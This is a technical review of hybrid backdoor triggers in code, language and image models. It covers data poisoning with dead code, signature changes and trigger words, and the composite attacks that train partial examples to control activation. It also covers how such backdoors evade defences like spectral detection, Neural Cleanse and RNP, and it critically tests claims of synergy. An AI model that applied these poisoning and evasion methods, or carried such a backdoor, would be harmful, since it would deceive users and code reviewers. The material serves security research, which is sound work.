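# Hybrid Backdoor Triggers: Whether Combining Trigger Types Raises Attack Success and Resistance to Defences

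## Backdoors, triggers and the case for combining them

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour, learned in training, that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose. On all other inputs the model works normally, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Researchers have built backdoors into models that classify images, generate text, and analyse or write program code. Triggers come in families, such as coloured patches on images, rare words in sentences, and lines of code that never run. A hybrid trigger places two or more triggers from different families, called its components, in the same input.

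The argument that components work better together than apart comes from work on code models, which learn largely from public repositories that almost anyone can contribute to. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, 2020) began the study of backdoors in deep-learning models of code, borrowing the idea from image recognition. Later work still uses much of its vocabulary.

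### How poisoning plants a backdoor

A code summariser is a model that reads a function and writes a short description of it. It is trained on functions from public repositories, each paired with a description written by a programmer. An attacker can pick a small number of these pairs, insert a trigger into each function, such as a line that never runs, and add a marker phrase to each description. This tampering is called data poisoning. *Hybrid backdoor attacks for deep code models* (Geng, 2025) used the marker phrase "there is a backdoor attack", which is harmless and easy to count.

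The training procedure stays the same: the model learns to reproduce the description paired with each function. For clean pairs, that means working out what the function does. In the poisoned pairs, the marker phrase appears with the trigger whether the function sorts a list or opens a file, and the trigger hardly occurs anywhere else, so the model learns to link the two as a shortcut. After training, a function that reverses a string gets its ordinary summary, but the same function with the extra line gets a summary containing the marker phrase. A real attacker would want a more harmful output. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, point to tools that summarise proposed code changes for reviewers. A backdoored tool could describe an unsafe change in reassuring words, and the reviewer might accept it.

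Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi define a backdoor as a pair of functions. The trigger operation t turns an input x into a slightly different input t(x), and the target operation r turns the correct output y into the output the attacker wants, r(y). The attacker wants the trained model F to satisfy F(t(x)) = r(y) with high probability. A target is static if r(y) is the same for every y, and dynamic if r modifies y, as when the marker phrase follows an otherwise correct summary. In Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's Java tests with a recurrent network, static targets succeeded on at least 97% of triggered inputs after 1% poisoning, while dynamic targets stayed below 70% even at 10% poisoning. Geng counts a success whenever the marker phrase appears, regardless of the quality of the rest of the summary, which is an easier test than an exact match.

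### Measuring a backdoor

The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that carry a trigger and the attacker's chosen output. Ten poisoned functions in a training set of 10,000 make a rate of 0.1%. An attack's success can't be predicted from the rate alone. Wang and colleagues poisoned 1 function in 10,000 and got no working backdoor in either of two code models, CodeT5 and CodeT5+. When they poisoned 20 in 200,000, also a rate of 0.01%, every trigger type they tried worked on both models. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough for a working backdoor and 100 were not, although the 250 made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

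Training settings also affect attack success. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, Wang and colleagues found that average attack success fell from above 80% to below 5% when they raised the batch size, the number of samples used in each model update, from 1 to 32. A fair comparison between a hybrid trigger and its components therefore uses the same dataset, number of poisoned samples and training settings, as well as the same poisoning rate.

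The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output. If 1,000 test functions carry the trigger and the marker phrase appears in 850 summaries, the ASR is 85%. Practically all of that comes from the backdoor, since a clean model would almost never write the phrase by chance. In classification, a clean model can also produce the attacker's chosen output by mistake, so an ASR means little without the rate at which that happens. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack meant to get defective code past models that check for defects. With one dead-code trigger and 0.1% poisoning, the method reached an ASR of 70.7%, but a clean model already let through about 57% of the defective programs, so the gain was only 14.0 points.

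The false activation rate is how often the backdoor fires on an input that lacks the full intended trigger. Published figures measure it in at least two ways. Wang and colleagues run the model on clean inputs. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) studies a backdoor that needs two trigger words in different parts of a prompt, and measures the rate on inputs with one of the words missing or in the wrong place. The second measure is more useful for hybrids because it can show that the model has attached the behaviour to a single component, which the first can miss. Suppose the marker phrase appears on 1 of 1,000 clean functions, and on 300 of 1,000 functions that contain the dead code but not the changed signature. The false activation rate is 0.1% by the first measure and 30% by the second. Souly and colleagues report the complement,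 near-trigger accuracy, which is the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally. A near-trigger accuracy of 98% is a false activation rate of 2%.

Clean performance is the model's quality on inputs without a trigger. It is usually measured by accuracy for classification, and often by BLEU, a score for overlap with a human-written reference, for summaries. In tests by Wang and colleagues, CodeT5 trained on clean data scored 19.3. They treated a drop of more than 5% as noticeable, so a backdoored model would have to score below about 18.3 to fail by that standard. Poisoning at low rates does not always reduce clean performance. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's recurrent network had an F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) of 36.4 on clean Java data, and 37.3 after they poisoned 1% of the data with fixed dead code.

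### Trigger families in code

Changing one character may stop a program from compiling, whereas an image with a few altered pixels is still an image. Lee and colleagues draw three requirements from earlier work on code triggers. The changed program must still compile, or automatic filters will reject it. It must behave as before, or tests and reviewers will catch it. The pattern must also be rare in natural code, or innocent inputs will set off the backdoor. *Multi-target Backdoor Attacks for Code Pre-trained Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) notes that inserting a rare word into running code may make it fail, so the first two requirements rule out this simple method from text attacks.

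Dead code meets the requirements because it doesn't change how the program runs. It is usually a conditional statement whose condition is always false, so that execution never enters the branch, or an assertion that is always true. A fixed trigger puts the same statement into every poisoned sample. A grammar-generated trigger draws a new statement for each sample from a small set of rules, which vary the type of statement, the false condition and the message inside. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi expected models to learn the varied version less easily, but found it almost as effective, with 97.2% success compared with 99.9% for the fixed trigger, on Java with a static target and 1% poisoning. Wang and colleagues, however, found that fixed triggers beat grammar-generated ones at poisoning rates between 0.01% and 0.1%, where each poisoned sample matters more. Compilers remove some dead code,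 but only where a simple analysis can prove that it is dead. For example, the clang/LLVM compiler does not detect that a sine can never be below minus two, even at its highest optimisation level.

Renaming an identifier changes the name of a variable or function everywhere it occurs within its scope. The program runs the same as long as each use still matches its definition. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, distinguish attacks that add a short suffix to an existing name from attacks that replace the name outright. Some attacks mix several kinds of name, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) lists method names, variable names and the names of programming interfaces. Li and colleagues say they avoid renaming because a defender can remove the trigger by rewriting all variable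 names to a standard form.

A function's signature is the line that declares its name and parameters. The signature triggers in Geng give a parameter a particular style of name, or ensure that the function has a parameter of a particular type. Geng treats these as a separate family, although renaming a parameter is also a case of renaming an identifier. The function still computes the same result, because its body either uses the parameter's new name or ignores the added parameter. However, the change can break code that calls the function. If an added parameter has no default value, every caller must supply another argument, and in Python, renaming a parameter breaks callers that pass it by name. Neither problem would show in a training set of isolated functions.

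Comments are the easiest place to hide a trigger without affecting the program, because the compiler or interpreter discards them while the model reads them. Li and colleagues inserted very rare words into the natural-language comments that accompany code. Wang and colleagues used a code model to write a line to suit each function, then commented it out. That trigger differs in nearly every sample. Models learned it less reliably than fixed dead code, and the backdoor activated more often on clean inputs. Defenders can also remove comment triggers by stripping comments before training.

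The last family replaces a common code pattern with a rarer equivalent. Ye and colleagues give the examples of turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop and writing out the shorthand for adding one to a counter in its longer form. The program does the same work as long as the new version performs the same steps in the same order on every path. The change adds no useless statement for a defender to delete and no strange name to normalise. Ye and colleagues gathered 25 such patterns and selected those that are rare in public code and that a model learns early in training. A related trigger replaces a number with a sum or product of equal value, such as (4 + 6) × 2 for 20. Ye and colleagues class this trigger as dead code, while Lee and colleagues class it as a change to an expression, so whether a given pair of triggers counts as a hybrid can depend on whose classification one uses.

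Image and text attacks have counterparts to most of these. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) sorts image triggers into patches stamped on the image, patterns blended into it, semantic triggers (features natural to the scene) and transformations of the whole input. According to *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), text attacks first used rare words, inserted sentences and altered characters, and later used less visible triggers such as writing style or sentence structure. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) also lists prompts and the way a particular model paraphrases. A patch or a rare word resembles fixed dead code because the attacker adds new content, while style and syntax triggers are closer to pattern replacement. Some triggers span two media. Huang and colleagues, for example, combined a red square on an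 image with an ordinary word in the accompanying question.

### Three claims for hybrid triggers

*Trojans in Large Language Models of Code* (2024), a classification of triggers, already has a category for triggers that span several features of the input, so Geng's claim that no earlier approach had considered combining trigger types is too strong. The classification cites a 2021 attack on code completion and illustrates the category with a trigger that sits partly in a comment and partly in the code. Geng does explain why a combination should help, and compares a signature change plus dead code with each alone. The argument has three parts, all presented as things that hybrids "could potentially" do, and each can hold without the others.

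Hybrids, on the first claim, "achieve higher ASR through synergistic effects". Geng offers three reasons. The signature and the dead code cover different aspects of how a model represents code. If one component fails to activate the backdoor, the other can still do so. And several consistent cues in training strengthen the association with the target. Backup and strengthening lead to different predictions. If the components only back each other up, the hybrid fails only when both fail. With component success rates a and b, and failures that are independent of each other, its success rate is

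1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

This is the independence baseline, and synergy means a result above it. Components that succeed 60% and 50% of the time give a baseline of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%. A hybrid at 90% would show some synergy, but one at 75% would show none, even though it beats its better component by 15 points. An ASR above the baseline in repeated training runs, with the number of poisoned samples held equal, would support the claim. An ASR at or below the baseline would count against it, even if the hybrid beat both components. The test is not useful when both components already succeed almost every time. Two components at 95%, for example, give a baseline of 99.75%, which leaves too little room to detect a further gain.

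A hybrid trigger's higher ASR may come from its length rather than from combining types. Wang and colleagues lengthened a fixed dead-code trigger by adding tokens, the word-like units that a model reads. At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, average ASR on CodeT5+ was 2.4% for triggers with one to five added tokens and 29.6% for those with six to ten. A hybrid is nearly always longer than either component, so to show that combining types helps, it should also beat a single-family trigger of the same length.

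Hybrid triggers are said to gain stealth "by distributing the attack signature across multiple dimensions". This claim concerns detectors that examine a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers into which it converts each input. Poisoned samples often leave a trace, called a spectral signature, along the direction in which these representations vary most. If a hybrid's two components left weaker traces along two directions instead of a strong trace along one, a detector that ranks samples along a single direction would miss more of the poisoned samples. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar hypothesis for text, that a trigger based on the meaning of a whole prompt may leave more diffuse traces than a fixed word. The design of the trigger alone does not guarantee either effect. The components of a hybrid trigger always occur together in the poisoned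 samples, so a model may well learn them as one feature with one direction.

Geng supports the stealth claim with a formula. If a spectral defence detects the signature trigger at rate γs and the dead-code trigger at rate γd, it detects the hybrid at a rate of at most 1 − (1 − γs)(1 − γd). This upper bound is never lower than either component's rate. For rates of 50% and 40% it is 70%, so the hybrid could satisfy the formula and still be easier to detect than either component. Testing the claim requires measuring detection recall, the share of poisoned training samples that a defence finds. Recall would have to be lower for the hybrid than for both components under the same conditions, and the hybrid's trace in the representations would have to spread over more directions. A trace that still lay along one dominant direction would count against the claim, as would recall between those of the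 two components, because the attacker would then do better to use the less visible component alone.

Finally, hybrids should "increase resistance to defence mechanisms that target specific trigger types". *CodePurify* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes one such defence, OSeqL, which works against inserted dead code in classification tasks but fails against renamed identifiers. Another, CodeDetector, looks for tokens that harm the model's performance and may miss whole statements made of common tokens. A trigger that combined a renamed identifier with dead code made of common tokens would therefore contain one component that OSeqL misses and another that CodeDetector may miss. This helps the attacker if the model has learned to activate the backdoor in response to either component alone. If the backdoor requires both, a defence can stop the trigger from working by removing just one.

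A high ASR after a defence removes one component would support this claim, provided it is also higher than the surviving component achieves when the attacker trains with it alone. Without that comparison, the result could mean only that the defence does not cover the surviving trigger family. A collapse in ASR after the loss of either component would count against the claim. The claim as worded does not cover trigger-agnostic defences, which target the backdoor's behaviour or internal effect whatever the trigger looks like, and a hybrid that defeats a dead-code filter may still fail against them.

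## What a model learns when triggers are combined

A model can learn an any-one backdoor, which activates when at least one trigger component is present, or an all-required backdoor, which activates only when every component is present. Which one it learns depends partly on how the attacker arranged the triggers in the training data and partly on which component is easier to learn.

### How attackers arrange several triggers

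Papers use the term "multi-trigger" inconsistently, so it doesn't reliably indicate how the triggers are combined. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) uses it both for distinct triggers in one model and for components that jointly form one condition. *LoRAScan* (2026) uses it only for triggers that can each activate the backdoor alone, and calls a backdoor that needs several keys "composite". *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead defines multi-trigger attacks as those that activate only when all the triggers appear together.

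Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, supply notation for image classifiers that carries over to code and text. Hybrid triggers come from stacking the components in one sample. If t₁ to tₘ are the trigger operations, the poisoned input is their composition,

x_h = tₘ(… t₂(t₁(x)) …),

and the attacker pairs it with the chosen output. The order matters little for a signature change and a piece of dead code, which alter different lines. It could matter for image patterns. Li, He and colleagues blend each new pattern at 25% strength over the result of the previous step, so by their formula the first of four patterns makes up about 11% of the final image and the last makes up 25%. They report that the order nevertheless had little effect on ASR.

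Parallel poisoning plants each trigger in its own separate set of samples. The poisoned data are then a union of subsets,

D_b = D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ … ∪ Dₘ,

where Dₖ holds the samples with trigger tₖ, and the overall poisoning rate is the sum of the rates for the subsets. With 100 poisoned samples and two triggers, stacking gives the model 100 examples of each component, while parallel poisoning gives it 50 of each. A comparison at the same overall rate therefore favours the stacked components.

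Attackers can also plant triggers one after another, with training in between. Training on the first poisoned dataset produces a model with parameters θ₁. The next attacker poisons more clean samples and continues training from θ₁ to reach θ₂. This resembles what happens when a company downloads a backdoored model and fine-tunes it on data that someone else has poisoned. The later trigger can weaken the earlier one, which Li, He and colleagues call overwriting. They call this arrangement "sequential", but elsewhere use the same word for adversaries who add their triggers to the same samples in turn, which is stacking.

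Triggers can also be combined in federated learning, where many clients train a shared model on their own data and a server combines their updates. *SoK* (2026) describes the standard distributed backdoor, in which the full trigger is split into pieces and each malicious client poisons its data with one piece. The attacker then uses the full trigger on the finished model. *More is Better (Mostly)* (2022) tested this on models that classify graphs. On one protein dataset, the full trigger succeeded at least about as often as any single piece, although no client's training data had contained it and the model had to extrapolate from the pieces. A model trained on a stacked trigger is given only the full trigger, so the open question is how it responds to the parts.

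### Why stacking leaves the rule open

In a dataset with stacked samples, poisoned inputs contain both trigger components, A and B, and have the attacker's output. Clean inputs contain neither and have normal outputs. Because no sample contains only one component, at least three rules fit the data equally well.

| Input contains | All-required rule | Any-one rule | Mostly the stronger component (here B) |
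|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| A only | Normal | Backdoor | Mostly normal |
| B only | Normal | Backdoor | Mostly backdoor |
| Both | Backdoor | Backdoor | Backdoor |

The first and last rows are the same under all three rules. An ordinary evaluation covers only these rows, because it measures clean performance on inputs with neither component and ASR on inputs with both. A model can therefore score perfectly on both measures under any of the rules.

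A simplified model shows what decides the middle rows. Suppose the network assigns a weight to each component, adds up the weights of those present, and activates the backdoor when the total exceeds a threshold c. Stacked samples require only that

0 < c < w_A + w_B.

With a threshold of 5, weights of 4 for trigger A and 4 for trigger B produce an all-required backdoor. Weights of 8 and 8 produce an any-one backdoor, and weights of 1 and 9 produce one that responds to B and ignores A. Parallel poisoning with a shared target is more restrictive because each trigger must pass the threshold by itself. The model therefore learns the any-one rule directly, and the combination should also work.

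Real networks are more complicated, but in several experiments they relied mainly on one component of the combined trigger. In *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*, Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021) studied models that answer questions about images. The triggers were a word at the start of the question and a patch in the middle of the image. Models trained only on samples with both triggers generally learned to activate on just one, usually the word. This is probably because the word reaches the model intact, while the patch first passes through an object detector that was not trained to detect it and may distort or drop it.

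Huang and colleagues saw an even clearer case when they trained LLaMA-7B, a language model, to label the emotion in short messages. They placed one trigger word in the instruction and another in the message, with "joy" as the target label. When all the poisoned samples were stacked, at a poisoning rate of 10%, the attack succeeded on 100% of inputs with both words, 99.96% with the message word alone and 1.86% with the instruction word alone. The backdoor needed only the message word, which also worked on 93.83% of inputs when it appeared in the instruction instead.

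Other models learn something between the rules in the table. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, trained LLaMA 3.2-3B to misclassify text that contained "James Bond". An unrelated name produced the target label about 20% of the time, which was the model's ordinary error rate. Each word alone had a partial effect, raising the rate to 42.73% for "James" and 40.76% for "Bond", while the full name raised it to 86.76%. Reversing the words lowered the ASR considerably, so the model had also learned something about their order. Two words of one phrase belong to the same trigger family, so this is not a hybrid, but it is an example of a complete four-row measurement, covering neither part, each part alone, and both together.

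### Measuring all four rows

The basic diagnostic is to make the four versions of each input in a test set and run them all through the same model. Inputs whose correct output is already the attacker's target should be left out, because they count as successes whatever the model has learned. The row with neither component then gives the rate of ordinary errors.

The two single-component rows need separate figures, because a pooled figure can hide a difference between the components. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained toxic-comment classifiers with two-word triggers in *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit*, and reported a single accuracy for all inputs containing only one of the words. BERT's accuracy on these inputs, after training without partial examples, was between 56% and 67%. If half the inputs contained each word, this could mean that one word nearly always fired the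 backdoor and the other never did, or that each fired it a little under half the time. XLNet's accuracy was as low as 20%, so with the same split both words must have fired the backdoor often.

Testing one trained model may not be enough either, because the training data fit more than one rule and the stronger trigger component can differ between models. With the same task and the same two words, at a poisoning rate of 1%, Huang and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B responded to the message word alone on 16.73% of inputs and to the instruction word alone on 0.08%. In LLaMA-13B the instruction word was stronger, at 17.00% against 4.82% for the message word. In LLaMA-30B the message word was again stronger, at 39.38% against 0.55%.

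The four rows do not measure synergy, because they come from one model trained on the combination, and the independence baseline needs the success rates of models trained on each component alone. Suppose an all-required backdoor fires on 2% of inputs with either component alone and on 100% with both. A baseline computed from these rates would be about 4%, so the hybrid would seem to show strong synergy, even though the attacker had only trained the model to ignore single components.

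The model may also learn a looser rule than any test with the exact trigger components would reveal. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also elicit harmful responses from backdoored language models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. It is therefore useful to test near variants and misplaced components as well.

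### How partial examples teach the all-required rule

An attacker who wants an all-required backdoor can add training samples that pair only part of the trigger with a normal output. In the simplified model, a sample with A alone incurs a penalty whenever A's weight exceeds the threshold, so training lowers that weight. Samples with B alone do the same for B. Samples with both keep the sum of the weights above the threshold. The all-required rule is then the only one that fits all four cases: neither part, A alone, B alone, and both.

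In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, adding partial examples greatly increased accuracy on inputs with a single trigger word, to between 94% and 96% for BERT and to 98% or 99% for XLNet. The effect on attack success was less consistent. In one BERT test on toxic comments, ASR was 99.3% for single-word triggers and about 95% for two-word triggers with partial examples. In question answering, the two-word triggers had higher ASRs, 92.5% and 87.9%, compared with 83.0% for single-word triggers.

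A trigger with n components has 2ⁿ − 2 partial combinations, which is two for a pair, six for three components and fourteen for four. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes an earlier text attack, SOS, whose partial examples each lack exactly one trigger word. In the simplified model with positive weights, if every combination with one word missing stays below the threshold, every smaller combination does too. Examples with a single component don't guarantee that larger partial combinations stay below it. If three components each have a weight of 3 and the threshold is 5, each is harmless alone, but any two activate the backdoor.

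### The Composite Backdoor Attack

Huang and colleagues' 2023 attack centres on training the model with samples that contain only some of the triggers. The attacker is a provider who controls the whole training process and publishes the finished model. The attack allows any number of prompt parts, each with its own key, but nearly all the experiments use two, the instruction and the input. Training minimises the combined error on clean samples, fully triggered samples paired with the attacker's output, and partly triggered samples paired with the normal output.

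Examples with one key missing were not enough. The results below show the percentage of inputs on which LLaMA-7B chose the target label in the emotion task, at a poisoning rate of 10%.

| Keys in the prompt | Stacked samples only | Plus one-key examples | Plus misplaced pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction key only | 1.86 | 2.37 | 1.42 |
| Input key only | 99.96 | 2.61 | 1.66 |
| Both in the instruction | 95.22 | 44.25 | 1.42 |
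| Both in the input | 100.00 | 22.62 | 1.74 |
| Both, with places swapped | 93.95 | 3.01 | 1.23 |
| Both in the right places | 100.00 | 99.97 | 99.93 |

Training on one-key examples stopped the backdoor from activating on a single word, but it still activated on many prompts that had both words in the same part. Huang and colleagues then added examples with both words in the wrong places. All the false activation rates fell below 2%, and ASR barely changed. A clean model wrongly chose "joy" on 2.2% to 3.0% of the same tests, so the remaining false activations were no more frequent than ordinary errors.

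At a poisoning rate of 10%, the full version of the attack reached an ASR close to 100% on all three text datasets and all five main language models. That rate counts only samples with the complete trigger. By default, the attack also uses an equal number of each of five kinds of partial or misplaced example, so the altered samples equal 60% of the original training set. The attack needed many partial examples to limit false activations. For GPT-J-6B at a poisoning rate of 3%, halving their number raised the false activation rate for the instruction key from about 3% to 35%.

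The all-required rule was harder to learn from few examples. At a poisoning rate of 1% on the emotion task, the composite attack's ASR ranged from 28.1% to 81.5% across the five models, compared with 92.4% to 100% for the better of the two keys trained alone. Combining keys in this way therefore lowered ASR when the two results were not both near 100%. ASR also varied erratically with the poisoning rate. On LLaMA-30B, it was 96.5% at a rate of 3%, 50.3% at 5% and 100% at 10%. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model sometimes overlearns the partial examples and starts to treat the keys as a sign that it should behave normally. Chance differences between training runs might also explain these swings.

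When a red patch was paired with a word, the patch alone almost never fired the backdoor, but in some tests the word alone fired it on more than 60% of inputs, even with partial examples in the training data. Walmer and colleagues had found the same imbalance two years earlier.

Scattering the keys was also meant to make prompts look less suspicious. Huang and colleagues measured the rise in perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to a language model. On the emotion data, one key raised the message's perplexity by 572 and two raised it by 1,294, so a filter that checks each part separately has a smaller rise to detect when the keys are apart. This advantage disappeared over the whole prompt, where perplexity rose by 27.0 with scattered keys, 30.5 with both in the instruction and 22.3 with both in the message.

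Huang and colleagues say their main limits are that they concentrated on two prompt parts and cannot guarantee that their choice of partial examples is the best. They expect that dividing a prompt into many parts would make it hard to prevent every false activation. The defences they tried did little against the attack, but Chen and colleagues later cut its ASR from 100% to between 1% and 7% on two newer models.

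### A4O: weak image triggers in combination

In *A4O*, Vu, Tran and colleagues (2025) observed that a strong image trigger is effective but easy to detect, and that weakening it makes it less effective. They therefore combined several weak triggers, which might together be as effective as a strong one. They applied a slight warp, faint blended noise and a sharpening filter in turn to each poisoned image. For each component, they looked for the weakest setting with an ASR above 90%, then strengthened it so that the trigger would still work after changes such as rescaling.

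They too found that the model tended to rely on one component. To counter this, their "joint mode" adds training images that contain a single component and keep their true label. A second mode does the same with randomly altered versions of a component. The table compares the combination with models trained on each reduced-strength component alone.

| Dataset | Warping (ASR, %) | Noise (ASR, %) | Sharpening (ASR, %) | All three (ASR, %) |
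|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.72 | 10.62 | 93.77 | 99.96 |
| CelebA | 93.50 | 99.59 | 98.99 | 99.77 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 99.96 | 10.87 | 99.94 | 100 |

The hybrid beat its best component on all three datasets, but by small margins on two. On CIFAR-10 the independence baseline is about 99.5%, and the hybrid exceeded it by less than half a point. On CelebA the baseline is above 99.99%, and the hybrid was slightly below it. The experiment can't show synergy with components this strong. The noise trigger also seems to have contributed little on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, where its ASR alone was about 11%, far below the 90% required by the selection procedure.

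When Vu and colleagues gave the combined-trigger models a single component, ASR was around 20% to 40%. They take this to confirm that the backdoor activates only when all the components appear together. The figures fit a weaker conclusion, that the full trigger works much better than any one component. Joint mode also doesn't constrain how the model responds to pairs of components, so a backdoor of this kind might need only two of the three. A full test would measure the model's response to all eight combinations of the three components, with each either present or absent.

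The abstract describes the attack as "consistently bypassing state-of-the-art defenses", but the results are mixed. Neural Cleanse, which searches for an unusually small patch that turns any image into one class, missed the backdoor on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. Two detectors of triggered images, TeCo and MSPC, also did poorly. Their AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a triggered image as more suspicious than a clean one, was between 0.16 and 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing. TeCo's 0.16 on CIFAR-10 is less of a success for the attack than it appears, because a score that far below 0.5 means the detector did separate the two groups but ranked the clean images as more suspicious.

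RNP, a defence that removes suspect neurons, reduced ASR on CIFAR-10 to zero, but the attack made the defence impractical because the model's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 36.6%. Combining triggers was not enough to produce this effect. When Vu and colleagues combined the same triggers at their original strength, RNP cut ASR to 0.72% and left accuracy at 93.7%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the original-strength combination kept an ASR of 100%, so the result depended on the dataset as well as trigger strength.

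BTI-DBF, which reconstructs a trigger by first separating out the features of normal images, weakened the attack more. One version of this defence reduced ASR to between 0.17% and 8.98% on the three datasets, but accuracy fell severely on Tiny-ImageNet and slightly on CelebA. A variant of A4O that replaced the fixed warping with a learned trigger kept an ASR of 48.4% on CelebA. The original A4O and this variant both combined three triggers, so the extra resistance probably came from the learned trigger.

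### Accidental activation and lost components

An attacker wants a backdoor to stay inactive on ordinary inputs, because an accidental activation may reveal it. Suppose each of two trigger components appears by chance in 1% of ordinary inputs, independently of the other. A backdoor that requires both components would activate by accident on 0.01% of inputs, while one that requires either component would activate on 1.99%. Walmer and colleagues cite this reduction in accidental activations as a reason to split a trigger between an image and a question.

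The benefit is smaller when the components are related. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measured how often backdoored language models fired on 5,000 ordinary queries. Using two-word triggers instead of one-word triggers lowered the rate from about 1% to between 0.2% and 0.3%, which is still at least twenty times the rate expected if the two words were independent. Related words tend to occur in the same queries, and a model may also respond to part of a trigger.

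The advantage reverses when a defence, or routine processing such as code formatting, removes or damages a component. If each of two components has an independent 80% chance of surviving, an all-required backdoor can succeed at most 64% of the time, the chance that both survive, and an any-one backdoor at most 96%, the chance that at least one does. Geng's argument that one component can take over when the other fails therefore applies only to an any-one backdoor, which has a higher risk of accidental activation.

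## The signature and dead-code experiment: does the pair beat its parts?

Geng trained code summarisers on data poisoned with a signature change, with dead code, or with both. The combined trigger succeeded more often than either part alone in every setting. At the lowest poisoning rate, it beat the better part by about 11 percentage points, which is a useful gain for an attacker. However, two triggers that worked independently would have produced a larger gain, so the results do not show synergy.

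### The design

Geng fine-tuned CodeBERT, a 125-million-parameter model pretrained on code paired with natural language, to write summaries. The functions came from the Java and Python parts of CodeSearchNet, a public collection of functions with their documentation. The Java part has 164,923 training functions and 10,955 test functions, and the Python part has 251,820 and 14,918. Geng poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training functions. The lowest rate was 1,649 functions in Java and 2,518 in Python. With three triggers and two languages, these three rates gave eighteen settings.

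At a given rate, all three trigger types have the same number of poisoned functions, and every function poisoned with the hybrid contains both components. The comparison is therefore fair in one important respect, because CodeBERT encounters each component as often in the hybrid data as in the data for that component alone. The hybrid data contain no examples with only one component, so they don't determine whether the model learns an any-one or an all-required backdoor.

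The triggers are less clear, because Geng describes them twice and the descriptions differ. In the implementation details, the signature trigger renames a parameter to a fixed prefix plus a random number from 1 to 100 and, in Java, also ensures the function has a true-or-false parameter. The dead code is a conditional statement whose branch never runs. In the results section, the signature trigger is an integer parameter with one fixed name, and the dead code is an assignment to a new variable at the start of the function. Geng says this assignment will not run, but a statement in that position runs every time, even if nothing uses its result. The target is also ambiguous, because the published algorithm replaces the summary with the marker phrase, but in the list of settings below it, the phrase follows the normal summary.

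These details can change the ASR. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi found that a fixed output is much easier to plant than one that modifies the correct answer. Wang and colleagues found that at low poisoning rates, fixed triggers worked better than triggers that vary between samples. If the parameter name varied between functions and the dead code did not, the signature's lower ASR may come from that variation rather than from its trigger family.

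### What the pair achieved

| Setting | Dead code (ASR, %) | Signature (ASR, %) | Hybrid (ASR, %) | Hybrid's gain over dead code (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java, 1% | 78.6 | 67.8 | 89.5 | 10.9 |
| Java, 5% | 92.4 | 85.2 | 98.7 | 6.3 |
| Java, 10% | 97.8 | 93.6 | 99.9 | 2.1 |
| Python, 1% | 75.2 | 63.7 | 86.3 | 11.1 |
| Python, 5% | 88.9 | 81.5 | 97.2 | 8.3 |
| Python, 10% | 95.6 | 90.2 | 99.5 | 3.9 |

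The hybrid ranks first in all six rows, followed by dead code and then the signature. The hybrid's lead shrinks at higher poisoning rates because dead code alone gets close to 100%. At a 1% poisoning rate in Java, dead code failed on 21.4% of triggered functions and the hybrid on 10.5%, so adding the signature roughly halved the failures.

Adding the signature raised attack success somewhat less than poisoning five times as many functions did. Dead code alone at a 5% poisoning rate reached 92.4% in Java and 88.9% in Python, compared with 89.5% and 86.3% for the hybrid at 1%. The hybrid still gives a considerable advantage to an attacker who can slip only a limited number of functions into a public dataset.

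The poisoned models' clean performance barely differed between triggers. BLEU scores were between 42.8 and 43.3 for the Java models and between 32.1 and 32.6 for the Python models, and the hybrid never scored more than 0.1 below dead code. Geng concludes that the attack lowers BLEU by less than one point, but the results can't confirm this because they include no model trained on clean data.

Geng also calls the scores consistent with published results for CodeBERT, but gives no figures. Wang and colleagues' three clean models, which are different models trained on a smaller sample of the same Java collection, scored between 18.3 and 19.3. Versions of BLEU differ enough that these results may not conflict, but Geng does not say which version the experiment used.

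### Why the results do not show synergy

Geng takes the Java result at 1% as strong evidence of synergy because the hybrid's ASR is 16.3 points above the roughly 73.2% that Geng expects from "purely additive" effects. But 73.2% is the average of the two components' success rates, and it is lower than the 78.6% that dead code achieves alone. By this standard, a hybrid whose signature did nothing would still show 5.4 points of "synergy". Adding the two rates doesn't give a usable baseline either, because they sum to 146.4%.

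The independence baseline is harder to beat. In Java at 1%, dead code fails on 21.4% of triggered functions and the signature on 32.2%. If these failures are independent, both fail on 0.214 × 0.322, or 6.9%, of the functions, and a backdoor that needs only one of them to work succeeds on 93.1%. The hybrid succeeded on 89.5%, less than multiplying the failure rates predicts, although Geng describes the benefit of combining triggers as "multiplicative".

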